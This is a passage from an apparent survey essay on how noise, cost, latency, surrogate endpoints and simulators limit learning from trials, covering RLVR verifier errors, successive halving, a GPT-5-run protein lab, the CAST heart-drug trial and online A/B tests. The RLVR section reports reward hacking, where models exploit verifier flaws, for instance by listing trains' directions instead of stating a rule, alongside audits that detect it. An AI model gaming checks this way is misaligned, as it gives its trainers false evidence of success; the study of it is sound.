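With whole-question flips, late scores averaged within one percentage point of those with accurate tests at error rates up to 20%, and about two points lower at 30%. The title therefore fits these random errors, although the uncertainty range at 20% was from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. It fits the small judge much less well, because the judge's rewards rose during that run while the true score fell from 0.704 to 0.652.

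A third study seems to contradict the theory directly. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra computation can make up for a poor verifier. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, with random false positives and false negatives at rates from 0 to 50%, and had the models write 8, 16 or 32 answers to each question. Writing more answers helped but didn't fully offset the errors. By the formula they fitted to the larger model's results, false positive and false negative rates of 40% each lowered performance by about 18 percentage points, and writing four times as many answers recovered about 7.

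This conflicts less with Rad and colleagues than it appears to, because their prediction of an equal final result assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Mitsuhashi and colleagues went through the training problems once and applied such a penalty. Gupta and Joshi point out that, with a penalty, the theory predicts a final accuracy that depends on $J$, so longer training might not close the gap. Extra computation did compensate for some errors. In one comparison, a model that wrote 64 answers per question with 30% of verdicts flipped beat one that wrote four answers per question with perfect verdicts.

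Mitsuhashi and colleagues also found that false negatives did more harm than false positives, the opposite of what Gupta and Joshi report from Rad and colleagues. Mitsuhashi and colleagues' evidence on this point is weak because they ran each setting only once. Their formula even predicts that accepting 30% of wrong answers would raise accuracy by about seven points.

### Wrong answer keys

An error in an answer key affects every attempt at the question. If the key lists 12 but the correct answer is 14, every correct answer is marked wrong, no matter how many the model writes.

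Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that the effect then depends on whether the model ever writes 12. If it never does, all its answers fail and the question is wasted. If it sometimes does, training makes 12 more likely. Even wasted questions hurt performance. When Yang and colleagues replaced 10% of the keys with text the model was unlikely to write, it averaged 44.5% on six mathematics benchmarks. When they replaced half, it averaged 36.1%.

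Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied the more harmful case, in which the wrong keys are a model's own mistakes. Earlier researchers had reported good results from a training set in which every key was supposedly wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked the set and found that about 16% of the keys were right. After they removed the problems with right keys, a model trained on the remaining 12,769 scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format worked about as well as training it on the wrong keys. Across five sets of problems, making 10% of the keys wrong lowered scores by 1.5 points on average.

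The model earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong keys than from the right ones because it was already inclined to make those mistakes. Correcting the rewards for error rates didn't help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true rates. Such corrections assume that errors occur at random, but these errors depended on the question.

Their title and that of Plesner and colleagues describe different errors, although they sound incompatible. Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time the model returned to a question, so the errors tended to cancel out, whereas a wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time. Real datasets contain many such keys. Zhu and Kang checked a sample of 600 questions about databases and had to correct 372 of them. Models trained on the corrected sample were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than models trained on the original.

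Yang and colleagues replaced a suspect answer key with the model's own most common answer if that answer kept becoming more frequent during training. With half of the keys wrong, this raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9%. The method works because a model that learns from correct keys also improves on related questions whose keys are wrong. It would fail on a question where the model's most common answer is a persistent mistake.

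### Errors that a policy can exploit

A verifier may also be wrong about every output with some particular property, and the model can learn to produce such outputs. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and also every wrong answer with a certain property, and 1% of wrong answers have that property at first. $J$ is then 0.99. If the model learns to give all its answers that property, the check accepts everything and $J$ falls to zero. $J$ therefore depends on the policy as well as the verifier, and its value before training may be a poor predictor of how training will end.

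*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested this with sums of several decimal numbers, for which the researchers could compute every true answer. Gupta and Joshi report that a model's final accuracy was 85.6% with an accurate verifier, 64.3% with a verifier that had an exploitable error, and 0.6% with a verifier that had a different one.

The effect of wrongly rewarding outputs depended on whether they were better or worse than the model's other outputs. If they were better than average, the property that triggered the wrong reward spread along with good arithmetic until nearly every answer passed. The model then had no failures to learn from, and its progress stalled. If they were worse than average and already fairly common, training spread a bad method and the model lost the skill it had. Bad outputs that were rare at the start tended to disappear.

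The overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much a verifier harmed training. In one comparison, the verifier that accepted fewer wrong answers led to a worse result, probably because its errors all pushed the model's answers in the same direction. False negatives were much less dangerous than false positives. Even a verifier that at first rejected almost every right answer only delayed training, because the model learned to write right answers in a form the verifier accepted.

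Reward hacking is when a model gets high rewards through a flaw in the check without doing the intended task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found it in puzzles that ask for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The check tested only whether the output gave the right direction for the trains in the puzzle. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, often just listed each train's direction, which passes the check but is useless for any new train. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did this on up to 74% of hard puzzles. Helff and colleagues didn't find the shortcut in models trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o.

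A flaw in a check doesn't always lead to hacking. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete unit tests raised a model's training reward by about eight points but left its accuracy on new problems unchanged, and the number of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 updates. The model may not have found a pattern that reliably got wrong programs through the tests.

Trainers can look for such flaws before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes feeding a verifier many unusual outputs to see which wrong ones it accepts. During training, trainers can compare some of the verifier's verdicts with those of a more reliable check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses such audits to adjust the updates, which reduced hacking and increased the share of correct answers in small decision problems.

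How much outside checking a model needs depends on the type of error in its usual check. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using the accurate verifier for one update in ten was enough to turn a stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second update. Running more trials can make up much of the loss from random errors, but when an error is exploitable, more trials on the same check only reinforce the wrong behavior.

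## Cost: what each trial uses up

More trials reduce random error, but they also use more resources. Setting up the experiment uses some before the first trial, and each trial then uses more. A trial that fails may also do harm.

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, cost several billion dollars to build. It can produce about a billion collisions a second, so one more collision costs almost nothing. In a drug trial, however, the thousandth patient needs as much treatment and monitoring as the first. Researchers have reason to run as many trials as possible when each one is cheap, even if the equipment was expensive, and to choose them carefully when each one is expensive.

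### The cost of errors

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss why AI agents do better at some jobs than others. Cotra sorts tasks by how easy it is to collect data on them. Narayanan adds the cost of errors, which he calls a "related but distinct" dimension. In his experience, tools that research a question and write a report were more useful than agents that shop on the web. A bad report wastes some of the reader's time, whereas a shopping agent takes real actions that can be costly.

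Let $B$ be the learner's budget, $F$ the cost of setting up, $c$ the price of one trial, $p$ the chance that a trial fails, and $h$ the average harm from a failure. The number of trials the learner can afford is then

$$n = \frac{B - F}{c + ph}$$

Suppose each attempt uses $1 of computing, and 5% of a shopping agent's attempts end in a wrong purchase that loses $100. The expected loss is $5 per attempt, which brings the total cost to $6. A budget of $12,000 left after setup pays for 12,000 attempts at a harmless task but only 2,000 at shopping. If the agent improves until only 1% of its attempts end in a wrong purchase, each attempt costs $2. A learner's first trials are often its most expensive because it makes the most mistakes early on.

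No amount of money makes some harms acceptable. A hospital can't pay to let ten more patients die, so it has to limit the number of failures as well as the total cost.

Cotra asks whether AI could avoid these costs by learning in games, code and simulations, where mistakes do little harm, and then applying the skill to real tasks. Narayanan agrees that if this worked, it would count strongly against his view that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. He doubts that the price of computing will be a barrier for long, but at the time of the conversation he had seen no sign that more computing alone could make agents reliable.

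### Prices of single trials

The table gives rough prices for different kinds of trial. The rates for processor time, tokens, wages and patients are round assumptions, so only the orders of magnitude matter.

| One trial | Rough price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of a maths answer | A hundred-thousandth of a cent | 0.01 seconds on a processor at 5 cents an hour |
| One laboratory reaction that makes a protein | 3 cents | Ingredients for a 20-microlitre drop |
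| A long episode by a software agent | $1.30 | 131,000 tokens at $10 per million |
| An expert's comparison of two pieces of work | $100 | One hour of a professional's time |
| A phase 3 drug trial | $6 million to $60 million | 300 to 3,000 patients at $20,000 each |
| Training a leading AI model | Over $100 million | Sam Altman's 2023 statement about OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| A particle collider | Several billion dollars | Construction of the Large Hadron Collider |

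Cost limits the number of trials, while latency limits the number of rounds. Suppose a company has $1 million and two years, and each trial costs $1,000 and takes six months. It can run 1,000 trials in four rounds of 250. Another $1 million would let it run 500 trials per round, but still in only four rounds. A drug company can pay more hospitals to enrol patients at the same time, but it can't get a five-year survival result in one year.

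### Successive halving

A learner can save money by giving every candidate a small trial and spending more only on those that do well. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, analysed one such method, successive halving, and used it to choose the settings of a machine learning program, such as how heavily it penalises complicated solutions. The method trains all the candidates briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left.

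With 64 candidates and one hour of training each in the first round, the schedule is as follows.

| Round | Candidates | Extra hours each | Hours in this round | Total hours per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 64 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 15 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 31 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 64 | 63 |

The total is 384 hours of machine time. Training all 64 candidates for 63 hours each would take 4,032 hours, 10.5 times as much. With 64 machines, both plans finish after 63 hours because the finalists train for that long either way. Stopping the other candidates early adds no delay here because the learner can check a candidate partway through its training.

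Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that successive halving finds the best candidate if the budget is large enough. If two candidates' final scores differ by $d$, their order is sure to be right once each score is within $d/2$ of its final value. Clearly bad candidates reach that point early, so halving can drop them early. Equal training must continue for every candidate until the top two can be separated. In one example with evenly spaced final scores, the sufficient budget for halving grows like $4n\log_2 n$ for $n$ candidates, while equal training needs about $n^2$. For 1,000 candidates, that is about 40,000 units compared with a million.

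In an experiment with 64 settings for a program that predicts film ratings, training every setting equally took two to eight times as long as successive halving to reach the same error. Measuring error also takes time. On another task, some methods needed fewer training steps than successive halving but took longer overall because they measured the error after every step. Successive halving takes about $2n$ measurements for $n$ settings, regardless of how long the training lasts.

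Successive halving can fail when a good candidate starts slowly. Without knowing how fast the scores will settle, a learner can never be certain that a candidate it dropped wouldn't have won. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of how programs' errors fall as they get more data, tested the method on two sets of five learning programs. The method almost always picked the best program or the runner-up in the set whose error curves rarely crossed, but it did considerably worse in the other set, where the curves often crossed, because early leaders often didn't win in the end.

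### Mixing cheap and expensive trials

Successive halving starts from a fixed list, but a chemist may be able to mix ingredients in millions of ways. Bayesian optimisation picks new candidates as the results come in. It fits a statistical model that predicts the result of each untried candidate and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The learner then tries a candidate with a good predicted result or a very uncertain one, since either could turn out to be the best.

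A cost-aware version also considers price, for example by dividing the expected improvement by the cost of the trial. Suppose one reaction should raise the yield by 2 percentage points and costs $500 to test, and another should raise it by 0.5 points and costs $50. The first offers 0.4 points per $100 and the second offers 1, so the learner starts with the second. This rule can go wrong if the best reactions are all expensive, because the learner may spend its budget on small, cheap gains.

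The learner may also have a way to get a rough result that uses up less than an exact trial, such as a computer calculation that approximates a laboratory measurement. Multi-fidelity methods combine these rough results with exact trials. In *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) tested when the combination works better than exact trials alone. They measured how well the rough results predict the exact ones with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match. The discount in the last column is how much of the budget the combination saves, and a negative discount means that exact trials alone did better.

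| Search problem | Price of a cheap trial (exact trial = 1) | $R^2$ | Best discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porous materials | 0.065 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| How molecules interact with a solvent | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Polarizability, a molecule's response to an electric field | 0.167 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Polarizability, with a worse cheap source | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

In the last row, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues deliberately made the cheaper source more expensive and less accurate. One rule for choosing trials then saved almost nothing, and another had a discount of −1. If a rough trial costs 0.1 times as much as an exact one, giving up one exact trial allows ten rough ones. At 0.5 it allows only two, which may not be worth it if they are often wrong.

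As a rough guide, they recommend mixing cheap and exact trials when a cheap one costs less than a tenth as much as an exact one and $R^2$ is above 0.8. But a learner may not know $R^2$ until it has run some exact trials. Mixing can also lose its advantage near the end of a search, when the learner needs the best candidate rather than just a good one.

### A laboratory run by GPT-5

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a search with thousands of cheap trials in each round. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots prepared them in plates with 384 small wells, and the mixtures usually incubated for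 20 hours. The protein glows, so an instrument could measure how much each well had made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 |

The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 calculated from the best previous publication. It also made 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues did not repeat the earlier experiment, so differences between the laboratories may account for some of the gain.

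The six rounds took six months, long enough for more than 200 consecutive 20-hour incubations, so waiting for the reaction was a small part of each round. The ingredients were cheap. At the earlier publication's price of $1,676 per litre, a 20-microlitre reaction costs about 3 cents, and a full plate of GPT-5's mixtures, with four copies of each, costs about $10. These figures exclude plates, computing and robots, but Smith and colleagues say that materials, not staff, make up most of the cost of running such a laboratory.

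People also made the trials more informative. At first, copies of the same mixture often varied by more than 40% of their average, a problem recorded in GPT-5's notes. Staff changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. By the sample-size rule, going from 40% to 17% improves precision as much as running about 5.5 times as many copies of each mixture.

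The loop between GPT-5 and the robots does not fully explain the result. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, but by then GPT-5 also had internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best mixture, and the staff had improved the DNA and the cell extract. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the result covers only one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, six appeared clearly in a standard test.

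The plate results also predicted imperfectly how well a mixture would work in other containers. Smith and colleagues retested leading mixtures in 2-millilitre tubes, where the same 20-microlitre reaction gets more oxygen. Of the six finalists they list, the one with the lowest cost in tubes made the least protein in the 384-well plates, and the one that made the most in the plates ranked fifth on cost in tubes. Some of this may be noise, since the plate results varied a lot, but a team that tested only the plate winner in tubes would have missed the cheapest mixture.

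### GPT-6's protein designs

In November 2026, OpenAI had its GPT-6 models design new proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding to all five target proteins in laboratory tests. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) bound their targets. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of these small proteins, and specialised biology models supplied their amino acid sequences and helped choose which to test.

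At that rate, a laboratory has to make and test about nine designs for each one that binds, and about 26 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19%, or about one success in every five designs. The targets may have differed in difficulty, so the two rates are weak evidence about which program is better.

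In a second experiment, the model redesigned parts of antibodies and nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies). Of the 182 nanobody designs, 70% bound their targets, as did 66% of the 272 antibody designs. These higher rates make sense because the model started from proteins that already worked. At a 70% rate, three designs are enough for a 95% chance that at least one binds. The task was different from the one in the first experiment, so the two experiments don't count as successive rounds of learning.

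### Does computation limit AI research?

AI research also needs experiments, and many of them consist of training a model to see whether a new method works. If AI systems could do the thinking of thousands of researchers, the price of these experiments might still hold back progress. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights on computation $K$ and research labour $L$, a standard formula for total research effort is

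$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{(s-1)/s} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{(s-1)/s}\right)^{s/(s-1)}$$

where $s$ is the elasticity. Suppose labour grows a hundredfold and computation stays the same. If $s$ is 2.58, research effort grows about 35-fold. If $s$ is 0.5, it doesn't even double, and at zero the extra labour adds nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model, which counts raw computation, gives an elasticity of 2.58 because computing became much cheaper relative to wages and the companies bought far more of it per employee. At that elasticity, researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computation, perhaps by designing better experiments.

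Their second model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. The estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this model, extra researchers add almost nothing without more large experiments.

The disagreement matters for whether AI could improve itself ever faster on a fixed stock of computers. Whitfill and Wu find this plausible if the elasticity is above one. If it is below one, new ideas would have to become easier to find as algorithms improve, so quickly that even a fixed number of human researchers would produce runaway progress, which they consider fairly implausible.

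The data can't settle which model is right, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in the second model, and they acknowledge that the model's estimate could be badly wrong as a result. More recent work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computation for experiments among several possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it out of its model.

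The number of useful trials a given amount of computation allows depends on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, the computation for one full-size training run is enough for a thousand tests. But Whitfill and Wu note that an algorithm that works well for a small model may work badly for a much larger one. A thousand small tests could then lead researchers to choose the wrong algorithm, just as successive halving can drop a candidate that improves slowly at first.

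## Early measurements in place of late outcomes

A company testing a cancer drug can wait years to find out how long patients live, or it can scan their tumours after a few weeks. Tumour size is then a proxy for survival, and medical researchers call such a proxy a surrogate endpoint. Using one shortens latency and often reduces noise, because every scan gives a reading, whereas only some patients die during a trial and some of those die of something else. But it also introduces bias, because a drug can shrink tumours without prolonging life.

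### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that for a surrogate to be valid, the treatment must affect the outcome only through it. More exactly, once doctors know a patient's surrogate reading, learning whether the patient took the drug must not help them predict the outcome.

Suppose that people with a high level of some blood marker have a 10% chance of dying within five years, and people with a low level 4%. A new drug lowers the marker from high to low in every patient, so doctors expect mortality to fall from 10% to 4%. But the drug also damages the liver, which kills another 8% of patients. Mortality rises to 12% even though the marker improved. Among people with a low marker, those on the drug die three times as often as those not taking it, which violates Prentice's condition.

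A surrogate can also fail because something else causes both the surrogate and the outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give the example of clicks on an advertisement. Clicks and sales were strongly correlated in the past, but only because people who wanted the product were more likely both to click and to buy. If one in ten people who clicked on past advertisements made a purchase, the past rate would predict five more sales from a clickbait headline that brings in 50 more clicks, but there will be none if the extra visitors don't want the product.

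### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, people whose hearts often beat prematurely are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed these extra beats, but didn't know whether suppressing them saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested three of the drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

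The sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes a trial of patients who had at least six premature beats an hour, a weakened heart, and mild symptoms or none. They first took the drugs openly, and only those whose premature beats fell by at least 80% and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90% went on to the main trial. The organisers then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, without telling them or their doctors which.

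By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had passed the first stage. The organisers stopped giving encainide and flecainide soon afterwards, when patients had been in the trial for ten months on average. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on these two drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* gives final totals of 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo.

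| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, but they would have appeared successful in a trial that measured only heartbeats. A failure to suppress the extra beats can't explain the deaths, because every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug.

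If premature beats were merely a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have made no difference, so the extra deaths mean the drugs did harm in some other way, which the researchers couldn't identify. Moricizine did no better in a follow-up trial, where 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks, compared with 3 of 660 who weren't taking it.

Results based on late outcomes can also be misapplied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied the trial's result too widely, to people with heart conditions that the trial didn't cover.

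### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases if they improve a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, after which the FDA can convert the approval to a regular one or withdraw it.

*Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 77 conversions from accelerated to regular approval. At conversion, 25 of the drugs (32%) had been shown to lengthen survival. Over a median of five more years, evidence of longer survival emerged for only seven others, bringing the total to 42%. For the 52 without a demonstrated survival benefit at conversion, the confirmatory trial had also relied on surrogate measures. The review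 leaves out drugs that the FDA withdrew, so the share with a demonstrated survival benefit may be lower among all accelerated approvals.

These figures don't show that the other drugs fail to lengthen survival. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* makes this objection to an earlier study, in which 19 of 46 drugs had not improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials. For example, patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which can hide a real difference in survival. The objection is sound, but doctors still don't know whether many of these drugs prolong life.

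Waiting for better evidence can also deprive patients of years of life. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, gained from 90 accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 patients got a drug early, and together they gained about 76,000 years of life. Three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain, but nobody could be sure in advance which ones they would be. More than half of the patients took drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit. Medicare's extra spending per year of life gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

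The FDA now relies on early measurements more than it used to. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on an analysis of 385 approvals. Between 2006–2010 and 2021–2025, the share based mainly on survival fell from 40% to 18.7%, while the share based on response rate (the proportion of patients whose tumours shrink) rose from 10% to 42.6%. Most approvals based on surrogate measures were regular approvals, which don't require a confirmatory trial.

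### The surrogate index

Athey and colleagues reduce the bias by combining several early measurements. A better education may raise wages through mathematics, language and social skills, so a mathematics test alone would miss part of the effect. Their method has three steps:

1. In older records that include the late outcome, fit a model that predicts it from the early measurements and people's background characteristics.
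2. Use the model to predict the late outcome for each person in the new experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by four points and reading scores by two. In older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 percentage point higher. The predicted effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

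The method gives the right answer on average under three assumptions. The experiment must assign treatment at random, or as good as random given people's background. The early measurements together must meet Prentice's condition. People in the older records must also have the same late outcomes, on average, as people in the experiment with the same background and early results.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients, which ran a randomised trial in the late 1980s. In Riverside, 4,405 people entered the programme and 1,040 formed the control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set this result aside and tried to predict it from Riverside's early data. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places, without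 using information on who had received training there.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the average effect measured up to then was nearly twice as large. The programme's effect faded over time, and the index accounted for this because early jobs had only partly predicted later employment in the other three places. Athey and colleagues also report a 35% smaller standard error, which would otherwise require about 2.4 times as many participants.

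Because they had the full data, they could test the assumptions. Given six quarters of data, knowing who had received training no longer helped to predict employment, as Prentice's condition requires. Comparability failed, since the later employment rate in Riverside was about one percentage point lower than among similar people elsewhere. This may have changed the estimated effect of training very little, because a difference that affects the treatment and control groups equally cancels out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's.

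Researchers who need an answer after six quarters can't run these tests, and they wouldn't know that six quarters were enough when three were not. Without Prentice's condition, the six-quarter data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies, for use in similar programmes.

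### Evidence from online experiments

Large websites have far more experiments to learn from. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathers the experience of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The largest platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Each usually lasts a few weeks, although the platforms care most about results months later.

The experts largely agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results at 63 days, and the statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but the conclusions also agree when a change has no detectable effect at either date, and 63 days is still a short time.

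The exceptions tend to involve prices, aggressive attempts to raise revenue, and the quality of content. Facebook turned off filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

Prentice's condition is also hard to meet when a change is permanent, because the change keeps affecting users after the early measurements end. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found violations of both this condition and comparability in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. The paper's alternative method treats each past experiment as one data point. It finds the past experiments whose effects over the first 20 days were most similar to the new one's, and uses their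 later results to predict the new experiment's effect on day 55. This method predicted more accurately than comparable surrogate methods, but it needs many long past experiments, which few companies have.

Sigerson and colleagues also warn that a surrogate index can look more certain than it is. Its margin of error leaves out both the variation in the outcome that the early measurements don't predict and any bias from wrong assumptions.

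### When a proxy pays

A proxy is worth using if the extra rounds it allows make up for the bias. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, analysed a company that adopts every change with a positive measured effect on a proxy. If the true effects of different changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the average gain in the real outcome per test is

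$$0.4\,\rho\,\sigma_Y\,k_P, \qquad k_P = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2 + v_P}}$$

Here $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_P$ are the standard deviations of the true effects on the outcome and the proxy, $\rho$ is the correlation between those effects, and $v_P$ is the variance of the noise in the measured proxy effect. Bias lowers $\rho$, and noise lowers $k_P$. For a company that waits for the outcome itself, $\rho$ is 1 and $k_Y$ takes the place of $k_P$. If a round takes time $L_P$ with the proxy and $L_Y$ with the outcome, and gains add up over rounds of equal size, the proxy produces faster improvement when

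$$\frac{L_Y}{L_P} \times \rho \times \frac{k_P}{k_Y} > 1$$

Suppose the outcome takes a year, the proxy takes a month, and both are equally noisy. The proxy allows 12 times as many rounds, so using it leads to faster improvement if the correlation $\rho$ is above 1/12, or about 0.08. At a correlation of 0.5, the company improves six times as fast as it would using the outcome. If the correlation is negative, as it was for some of the changes to content quality, each round makes the product worse on average, and more frequent rounds make it worse faster.

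When money rather than time limits the number of tests, extra rounds don't help, so the proxy is better only if it is less noisy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) simulates a case with a correlation of 0.8. By the formula above, the proxy gives 1.6 times the real outcome's gain per test with 1,000 people in each group, but only 0.86 times with 20,000, because the larger test measures the real outcome precisely enough to use. Chou recommends a weighted average of the two that shifts towards the real outcome as tests get larger. The better a company's proxy, the more tests it should run and the smaller they should be.

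However, the correlation can change. It is usually estimated from past changes that nobody designed to raise the proxy, and optimising heavily for the proxy makes the correlation a worse guide in two ways.

Selection alone increases the error, much as in the winner's curse. If true quality and the proxy's bias vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one point, the top score will be about 1.1 points too high among ten candidates and 2.3 points too high among 1,000. But unlike with random noise, a retest would give the same inflated score.

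The learner may also find new ways to raise the proxy that don't improve the outcome, much as a language model can learn to exploit a verifier's errors. Sigerson and colleagues describe a company that uses activity on day 7 to predict activity on day 60. If the company starts sending a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before. The correlation $\rho$ then falls from round to round while the proxy keeps improving.

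The company can only notice this if it keeps measuring the real outcome in some of its experiments. Sigerson and colleagues think that even a few long experiments are enough to check a proxy. But companies tend to stop tests early when the first results are very bad, so they have less evidence on how well their proxies work for harmful changes.

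## Simulators and the gap between simulation and reality

A proxy shortens the wait by measuring something real at an early stage. A simulator replaces the real process with a program that computes what happens next from the current state and an action. In 2018, OpenAI gave a simulated robot hand about 100 years of practice at turning a block in 50 hours of computing. Practice on a real hand would also have required someone to pick up the block each time the hand dropped it.

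Simulation reduces latency, cost and danger together, and makes results easier to check. The program stores the exact position of the simulated block, so it can tell whether the hand has turned it correctly without a camera or a judge. But this check only confirms that the policy works in simulation. If the simulated fingers grip better than the real ones, the simulator is biased towards policies that rely on a firm grip.

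### The simulation lemma

In 2002 Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a limit on this bias, the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for a policy that runs both in the real environment and in a model of it, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the model's rewards, and $\delta$ the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state. The predicted value then differs from the true value by at most

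$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

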